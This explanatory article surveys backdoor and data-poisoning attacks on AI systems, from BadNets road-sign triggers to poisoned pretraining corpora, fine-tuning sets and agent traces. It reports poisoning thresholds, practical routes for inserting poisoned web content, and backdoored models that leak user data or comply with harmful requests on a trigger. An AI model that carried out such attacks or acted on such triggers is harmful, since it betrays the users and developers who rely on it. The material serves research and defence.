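# How backdoor attacks on AI systems work, from poisoned training data to activation at runtime

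## What a backdoor is and which stages it passes through

In machine learning, a backdoor, also sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a system shows only when a particular condition is present. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour the attacker wants it to cause is the target behaviour. Backdoors are a practical worry because developers train on data from the open web and start from models that other organisations publish. Whoever supplies the data or the model could plant a backdoor without the final owner knowing.

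A simple example is a backdoored classifier for road signs. It labels an ordinary stop sign "stop" but labels a stop sign with a certain small sticker on it "speed limit". A car that relied on the wrong label might drive straight across the junction. The sticker is the trigger and the wrong label is the target behaviour. An owner who tests the classifier on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, because stop signs without the sticker get the right label.

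Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built such a classifier. They started from a standard object-detection network and 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Each copy is a poisoned sample, a training example that an attacker alters or adds to teach the model to link the trigger to the target behaviour. After training on both clean and poisoned images, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without poisoned samples.

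Pictures of a bomb and of a flower also worked as triggers, with success rates of 94.2% and 93.7%. In the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Average accuracy obscures this drop, but a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed it. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of a single sign shows that the attack can work on a street, but not how often it would.

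To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only detects the sticker, and a final layer overrides the first network's output whenever the second detects the sticker. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture, but a single network's weights can have room for both tasks. The team found traces of this in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, where the first layer had filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was in the image.

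### Where the idea came from

The word comes from conventional software, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets an attacker in, for instance with a password that nobody else knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack on a machine-learning model. At the same time as the *BadNets* work, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) at Berkeley applied the password idea to face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their "key" was a pair of glasses meant to make the system identify any wearer as one chosen person.

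The two papers assume different attackers. In *BadNets*, the attacker runs the training on the user's behalf and can change anything about it, provided the finished network fits the user's architecture and passes the user's accuracy test. The attacker in the Berkeley paper doesn't know the network or the training data and can only slip in some extra images. Even so, an attack with purple sunglasses as the key succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned images in a set of about 600,000. When the key was one particular face, five images were enough.

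The poisoning rate, the share of poisoned samples in all the training data, was about 0.01% (57 in 600,000). This rate makes the attack look a little more impressive than it was, because the dataset covered 1,283 people with an average of about 470 images each, so the poisoned images came to roughly a tenth of an average person's class. NIST notes that poisoning a language model may also take only a relatively small part of the dataset.

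A poisoned sample can have a correct label. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, distinguish dirty-label attacks, which change the label as Gu and colleagues did, from clean-label attacks, which leave it correct. A person who checks labels against images can catch dirty-label samples but won't find a mismatch in clean-label ones. However, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST.

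### The general form

A sticker on a photograph is only one of the things that can act as a trigger, and systems built around language models offer many more. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the general case as a rule with two branches:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\
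p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here $s$ is the whole situation in which the system acts, $a$ is an output or an action, and the left-hand side is the probability that the system produces $a$. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The system follows a malicious policy when the trigger condition $T$ is true (1) and a normal policy when it is false (0).

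The situation $s$ has four parts, and $T$ can depend on any of them. The first, $x$, is the current input, which is the only part that matters for the road-sign classifier. The environment, $e$, includes documents that the system retrieves and descriptions of the tools it can use. Persistent memory, $m$, is information stored from one session to the next. The harness, $h$, is the software around the model that supplies its context, memory, tools and permissions and carries out its tool calls. So the trigger may be a phrase in a web page, the presence of a certain tool, a date, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding model whose trigger is a comment in a source file, which the user never types and may never see. The target behaviour is a command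 that sends the user's credentials to the attacker.

The condition can also combine several requirements. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detection methods. Some triggers worked only on one class of object, others only in one part of the image or in one colour. A tester who put the right sticker on the wrong type of sign would therefore have seen a correct answer.

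Matsuoka concludes from the formula that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness, because $e$, $m$ and $h$ have changed and $T$ may depend on any of them. The formula also does not specify where the hidden rule is stored. A rule in the parameters is a weight backdoor, but an attacker can get the same two-branched behaviour without changing the parameters by placing the rule in the agent's memory or harness configuration.

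### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the target behaviour occurs. Clean accuracy is the share of cases without the trigger that the model gets right. The false triggering rate is the share of cases without the trigger in which the target behaviour occurs anyway. Zhan and colleagues write $\pi$ for the model, $a^*$ for the target behaviour, $x$ for a clean input and $x_\delta$ for the same input with the trigger added, which gives

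$$
\text{ASR} = \Pr[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*], \qquad \text{false triggering rate} = \Pr[\pi(x) = a^*].
$$

The formulas differ only in whether the trigger is there.

A hypothetical test of the road-sign classifier uses 100 stop signs, 100 warning signs, and the same 100 stop signs again with the sticker on.

| Test images | Answer "stop" | Answer "speed limit" | Answer "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stop signs, no sticker | 94 | 2 | 4 |
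| 100 warning signs, no sticker | 3 | 5 | 92 |
| 100 stop signs, with sticker | 4 | 95 | 1 |

Clean accuracy is (94 + 92) / 200, or 93%. The ASR is 95 / 100, or 95%. The target behaviour is to label a stop sign as a speed limit, so only the stop signs without a sticker count towards the false triggering rate, which is 2 / 100, or 2%.

An attacker wants the first two numbers high and the third low. If clean accuracy were 60%, the network would never go into service, because the user in the *BadNets* scenario checks it on held-out images and accepts it only above a set accuracy. If 30 of the 100 plain stop signs came out as speed limits, any routine test would expose the fault and show the owner roughly what the backdoor is for. If the ASR were 5%, the attacker would fail 19 times out of 20. Such an attack can still do harm if the attacker can keep trying, as Zhan and colleagues point out about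 agents. Twenty independent tries would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same measures apply to text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. The backdoored version agrees with the user's suggestion when a certain short phrase precedes the question. A working backdoor of this kind has an ASR near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

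ASR figures from different papers should be compared with care because the definition varies. For classifiers, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) counts only images that the model labels correctly without the trigger, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. In the invented test, if the sticker changes the model's label for 91 of the 94 correctly labelled stop signs, the ASR becomes 91 / 94, or 96.8%. For attacks that aim to make a model comply with harmful requests, the same survey defines ASR as one minus the refusal rate.

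The owner of a model can measure clean accuracy at any time, but measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. The researchers who publish these figures know it because they planted the backdoor themselves. The owner of a suspect model does not, and good results on clean tests do not rule out a backdoor, because a model with a successful backdoor also does well on them.

### From training to use

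A language model learns its behaviour in several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then trains it on a much smaller set of examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. When Zhan and colleagues train coding agents, the SFT examples are records of successfully completed programming tasks, and the RL reward depends on whether the model's code changes fix the problem.

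An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads the task and proposes a step, such as opening a file or searching the web. The harness carries out the step and adds the result to what the model reads next, and this repeats until the task is done. The loop matters for a backdoor because it brings in outside text that may contain the trigger and turns the model's output into actions.

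Often no single organisation does all of this. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built by taking another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and putting it through further pretraining, a short round of SFT and large-scale RL. Nobody suspects a backdoor in Composer 2, but when training is split this way, an attacker who acts early has to account for training that somebody else does later, and the later developer inherits a model whose history it cannot fully check.

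A backdoor can pass through four stages on this route.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Clean data or a clean system, plus poisoned samples, altered parameters or a hidden stored rule | A system that links the trigger to the target behaviour |
| Survival | A backdoored model, plus the developer's own SFT and RL | A model in which the link is intact, weaker or gone |
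| Activation | The system in use, plus an input, document or tool result that makes $T$ true | The target behaviour: a wrong label, a text or a tool call |
| Persistence | Content from one session that reaches memory or configuration | A stored record that later sessions load again |

Not every backdoor passes through all four stages. A backdoor that an attacker places directly in an agent's memory doesn't go through the developer's training, and one in a road-sign classifier can't persist in memory because the classifier has none.

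In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. They took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the network might do. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, a sticker. When they started from an American network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker alone therefore lowers accuracy slightly, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, and the backdoor accounts for most of the larger drop. The effect was still much weaker than on the American signs, where nine in ten stop signs with the sticker were misclassified.

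### What resembles a backdoor and is something else

Planting a backdoor through training data is one form of data poisoning, and NIST classifies the forms by their goal. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which usually shows in its ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a small number of inputs the attacker has chosen. Backdoor poisoning changes its answers when an input contains a trigger, which the attacker can add to new inputs long after training has ended. Someone with access to the model file can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by altering the parameters directly.

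Ordinary faults can look much like backdoors from outside. Reese and colleagues found that a network that keeps confusing two classes is hard to tell from one with a backdoor, and this caused false alarms throughout their programme. Adversarial examples can also be mistaken for backdoor triggers. They are inputs designed after training to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. If a patch makes a classifier fail, the failure alone does not show whether an attacker planted a trigger or a tester has just found a weakness.

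Prompt injection attacks a language model through instructions hidden in content that the model reads. NIST explains that this works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so the model can mistake a sentence in an email for a command. Even a clean model may follow the malicious instruction, because the email itself contains it. A backdoor trigger can be an innocuous phrase that contains no instruction, because the rule is already in the system. One way to tell the two attacks apart is to give the same text to a clean copy of the system. If the clean copy also misbehaves, the attack was in the text. However, a developer who got the model from a third party may have no clean copy. A one-off injection normally ends with the session, unless the agent saves the text to memory, where it can become a dormant rule for later sessions.

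Conventional malware in a model file needs no trigger or trained response, because some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, can run ordinary program code as soon as a user loads the model. Matsuoka considers such malware easier to deploy reliably than a learned backdoor, but also easier to find with existing software-security tools. The repair depends on the type of attack. Clearing the conversation removes a one-off injection, and replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights, but a rule in the agent's memory remains after either step.

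Of these attacks, investigators have found only malware in public collections of models. Reese and colleagues report that the malicious models found there ran harmful code and did not rely on hidden triggers, and that no hidden triggers had been found in the wild as of January 2026. They also describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, so the lack of sightings is weaker evidence that those models are free of backdoors than it is for small image classifiers, where detection methods work better.

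## Planting a backdoor in a training corpus

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by writing poisoned documents that the developer collects with the rest of the training data. Training on these documents creates the backdoor. The attack's practicality depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker needs and how hard it is to get them into the corpus.

### How a few examples become a rule

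A language model learns to predict the next token through many small adjustments to its parameters, which make the token that actually comes next in the training text more likely. Each adjustment is a gradient step, and a setting called the learning rate controls its size. A step usually averages over a batch of many samples.

Suppose a few hundred training documents on unrelated subjects all contain the same odd string, followed by gibberish. A model learns mostly different things from a document about plant cells and one about software licences, but training on either one strengthens the model's association between the string and the gibberish.

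A toy model with two parameters shows why clean data need not undo this. Let $p$ be the probability of the target behaviour:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + v t)}}
$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The parameter $c$ sets how likely the target behaviour is without the trigger, and $v$ is what the trigger adds. Let $y$ be 1 if the target behaviour follows in a training sample and 0 if it does not. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes $v$ by

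$$
\Delta v = \eta\,(y - p)\,t.
$$

In a clean sample $t$ is 0, so $v$ does not change. Clean samples only keep $c$ low, which is why the model behaves normally without the trigger. In a poisoned sample $t$ and $y$ are both 1, so $v$ rises by $\eta(1-p)$. If $p$ starts at 1%, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the clean data hold $c$ steady, about 160 poisoned samples bring $p$ to 90%, however much clean data there is.

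This changes if the trigger also appears in ordinary documents, because those samples have $t = 1$ and $y = 0$ and so pull $v$ back down. Training settles where $p$ equals the fraction of the trigger's appearances that are followed by the target behaviour. With 250 poisoned documents and 750 ordinary ones containing the same string, $p$ settles at 25%, while a trigger that is rare in ordinary documents would keep it higher.

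A real network also has to learn to recognise the trigger, and it does so with parameters that serve other purposes too, so training on clean data can disturb the backdoor. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger the attacker needs when the network must learn to recognise it. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of poisoned samples and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, or how far it shifts an input. As $\pi$ shrinks, $\alpha$ must grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a linear model, which cannot learn new features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a model that learns its own. With a hundred times fewer poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger in the other.

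This is because the poisoned samples lead the feature-learning model to build a detector for the trigger alone, much like the second network that Gu and colleagues imagined beside the first. The effect on clean accuracy is of order $\pi^2$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small. Experiments on three standard small-image datasets showed the same advantage for feature learning. In this theory, however, a smaller poisoned fraction still requires a somewhat stronger trigger. The theory helps explain why poisoning takes little data, but it does not predict that a fixed number of samples will always be enough.

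### Dirty labels and clean labels

The same reasoning explains why clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct, usually need more samples than dirty-label ones. Suppose a filter sorts posts into "hateful" and "not hateful". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to hateful posts and relabels them "not hateful". The words in these posts still suggest "hateful", so the model makes a large error, which it can reduce by relying on the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless posts that are already labeled "not hateful". The model already classifies these correctly from their words, so it learns little from the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the same explanation.

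Suppose the model gives the label "not hateful" a 5% probability for a hateful post and a 95% probability for a harmless one. The error $y - p$ is then 0.95 for the dirty-label sample and 0.05 for the clean-label one, so the clean-label sample's first update to the trigger's weight is 19 times smaller. Some image attacks therefore do more than add a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 method that keeps the labels correct but also perturbs the images or generates new ones.

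Attackers may accept the extra work of making clean-label samples because checks for inconsistent labels are less effective against them, as *HalluProbe* (2026) notes. A high poisoning rate can also reveal an attack by biasing the model's predictions towards the target class overall, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026).

In text generation, the text that follows the trigger serves as the label, and it can look innocent even when the target behaviour is harmful. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on data in which some harmful requests carried a trigger word and were answered only with "Sure". No reply in the training data was harmful. When the trigger appeared in new harmful requests, the fine-tuned Llama models (open models from Meta) often output "Sure" followed by an answer, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to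 output "Sure" and stop. The attack is not strictly clean-label, because "Sure" replaces what should have been a refusal, but a filter that looks for harmful text would find nothing in the replies.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If success depends on this share, large models are safer because the attacker has to write more poisoned text as the corpus grows.

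Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. These 12 combinations used about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, which added 12 combinations. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. With three random seeds for each combination, the team trained 72 models in total.

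The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. This attack is crude, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

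$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).
$$

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

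With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model was trained on at the standard ratio, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column below shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035%.

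| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The larger models have both more parameters and more clean data than the smaller ones. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real effect of dilution. The runs on half and double the data help separate the two factors, because the clean data vary fourfold while the model size stays the same. In Anthropic's published curves for these runs, gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each dataset. The team did not repeat this test on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

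The same curves suggest that larger models need slightly fewer poisoned documents. The two largest began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The smallest model also had the weakest backdoor at the end of the 250-document runs. Its perplexity increased by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. These increases are averages over 300 prompts and don't show how many of the prompts produced gibberish, so they are not attack success rates.

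General damage to a model does depend on the poisoning rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on corpora with larger shares of corrupted text and no targeted backdoor, and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. So as the corpus containing an attacker's 250 documents grows, the backdoor may remain while any loss of general quality becomes too small to detect.

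### Density and near misses

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that requires more than producing noise: switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed pretraining from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. ASR again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. At lower rates, the model trained on more clean text before reaching the same number of poisoned samples, but this made little difference to ASR.

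The attack did need more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into batches. In these runs, they made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The team hypothesises that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. With 1,024 samples per batch, 1,024 poisoned samples could fill half of each of two batches, giving the model two steps to learn from, or a tenth of each of ten batches, giving it ten. The team did not test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, scattering poisoned documents across a web corpus helps the attacker, because few of them would share a batch.

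The team also tested Pythia checkpoints from three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, by training each on ten batches of only poisoned samples. At the same learning rate, all three reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after four batches. The last checkpoint was not noticeably harder to poison than the first, despite having had four times as much clean training.

A backdoor that also responds to phrases resembling the trigger is easier to find by accident. The team measured this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. This accuracy stayed high when the team mixed poisoned and clean samples. After the batches of pure poison, it fell somewhat, then returned to nearly 100% as the model trained further on clean data. This training also weakened the backdoor, but slowly, so for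 a while it mainly made the trigger more exact. The poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version on all the standard tests the team ran.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples could insert poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. They mixed the poisoned samples with an equal number of refused harmful requests and with harmless examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate. A model trained on 100 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all the harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to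 the trigger.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. For the switch to German, ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Fifty samples are 5% of the smallest set, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest. The team fitted a formula to these runs, with $\beta$ for the number of poisoned samples and $n$ for the size of the dataset:

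$$
\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}
$$

If $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, $\beta$ has to rise by only about five to keep the attack success rate the same, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". The team warns that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact figure means little.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team lowered a learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1, the number needed for an attack success rate of 80% rose from 20 to 90. The toy model predicts that a learning rate 16 times smaller would require 16 times as many samples, but the team needed only 4.5 times as many.

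The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning. At the end, after thousands of harmless examples, twenty were too few but a hundred were enough. The harmless data had apparently made the behaviour harder to learn, and the team has no good explanation for this. Clean data are therefore less neutral in a real model than in the toy model.

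Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold for the "Sure" backdoor, which started working at about 50 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both common and rare words worked as triggers. This is consistent with the point about rare triggers, because the trigger always came at the very end of a request, where even a common word is unusual.

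### More complex behaviours

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not put the models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They say more complex behaviours might need more data, and experiments from 2026 suggest that such behaviours often do.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to add a hidden, malicious tool call to its normal work once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as planted if its attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success was common from about 1,000. This supports the view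 that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues.

The threshold is about ten times higher than for switching to German. This could be because the behaviour is more complicated, the trigger is a date, or the bar for success is higher, but the experiment does not show which of these accounts for the difference. Chance also has a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same data mix, differing only in random seed, had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

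The clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models showed the target behaviour in no more than 2% of cases without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. In the toy model's terms, there were too few clean samples to keep $c$ low.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating 250 poisoned documents as a general figure. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each model on clean data to work as a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once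 in 32 tries. Even by this generous measure, all five runs with 250 poisoned documents scored 0%. With 2,500 documents, the best result was 1.4%, from a 4-billion-parameter model. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the score at 4 billion parameters reached 92.7% with the more effective of two kinds of trigger.

These documents were only about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as 250 of the longer ones. Hu and colleagues also measured the backdoor only after all later training, so a score of 0% could mean that it never formed or that it formed and was lost. The documents' content mattered as much as their number. At the same poisoning rate, documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose led to the 92.7%, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour led to only 3.2%.

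It is also unclear whether the number stays constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the scores were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and results at this scale vary a lot between seeds.

Other work finds no simple relationship with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that changes the model's classifications worked well at most sizes, but its success rate was only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. That same model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops it from refusing requests. A backdoor that shifts the tone of answers worked in several models but failed completely at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

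A backdoor may also work only on prompts similar to the poisoned samples, as *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports for coding agents. At poisoning rates of up to 10%, the attack sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data but never on other kinds of task. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence of how many documents it takes to make models of the tested sizes produce gibberish, but weak evidence of how many an attacker would need to make a finished product take a harmful action.

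### Getting documents into a corpus

According to Anthropic, the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any poisoned documents into a training set, rather than the exact number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to poison training data in their 2023 paper *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites their estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before a dataset builder copies it. Souly and colleagues report that the 2023 paper estimated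 an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That share of Dolma is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Wikipedia is a small and closely watched part of the web, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the corpus, and looked at comment sections on ordinary websites instead. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product of three factors. Of about 182,000 pages from a recent web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the team replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those,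 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality that the makers of Dolma 3 use:

$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to make about 186,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting.

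The estimate does not account for spam protection that blocks automated comments, because the team posted nothing on live websites. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than the one the team tested. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so a page with one comment contains far less poison than the 1,680-token documents in the experiment that produced the figure of 250. An attacker might therefore need more than 250 such pages.

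The type of poison also affects an attack's chance of success. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed the signal from gibberish attacks, the kind for which Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents suffice. But about two thirds of the false claims written as ordinary prose kept their meaning.

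## Planting a backdoor through agent training traces and supplied models

Developers train agents on records of other agents at work as well as on web text. Such a record, called a trace, is a sequence of observations and actions:

$$
(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \dots, (o_T, a_T)
$$

At step $i$, the agent reads an observation $o_i$, such as a web page, a tool result or a message from the user, and then takes an action $a_i$. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each action from what came before it. If a harmful action always follows a certain observation in the traces, the model learns to take that action after that observation.

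Paying people to demonstrate tasks is expensive, so developers often have a powerful model, the teacher, carry out tasks on websites and with tools. They then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model, the student, on traces, the records of what the teacher did. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that separating these two steps lets developers filter, rebalance and reuse the traces. But it also means the student's developer may know little about where the traces came from or which pages the teacher visited.

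In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for an attacker to exploit this process. In direct poisoning, a data supplier delivers altered traces. In environment poisoning, a compromised page or tool misleads the teacher, and the student learns from the teacher's mistake. In both cases, the backdoored agent was meant to send the user's personal details, or the goal the user had set, to the attacker's server.

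The team used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service and uses tools to look up and change orders, while another model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites. The task success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share in which it sends data to the attacker.

### Altered traces from a supplier

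For τ-Bench, the team had Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, and kept only the successful attempts, about 4,000 traces. In a poisoned trace, the trigger appears in the result of an ordinary tool call. The agent's next action sends the customer's data to the attacker, then it returns to the task and finishes it. A developer who keeps only successful traces would therefore keep the poisoned ones too.

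The team fine-tuned two smaller Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 115 new retail tasks, three times each.

| Training data | 3B: task success | 3B: ASR | 7B: task success | 7B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.99% | – | 22.61% | – |
| Clean traces only | 36.81% | – | 41.74% | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.04% | 47.04% | 35.40% | 99.70% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.49% | 99.66% | 36.52% | 100% |
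| 50% poisoned | 29.57% | 100% | 39.13% | 100% |

With 200 samples (5% of the data) poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in nearly every task that contained the trigger. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same result, but the smallest model tested did not.

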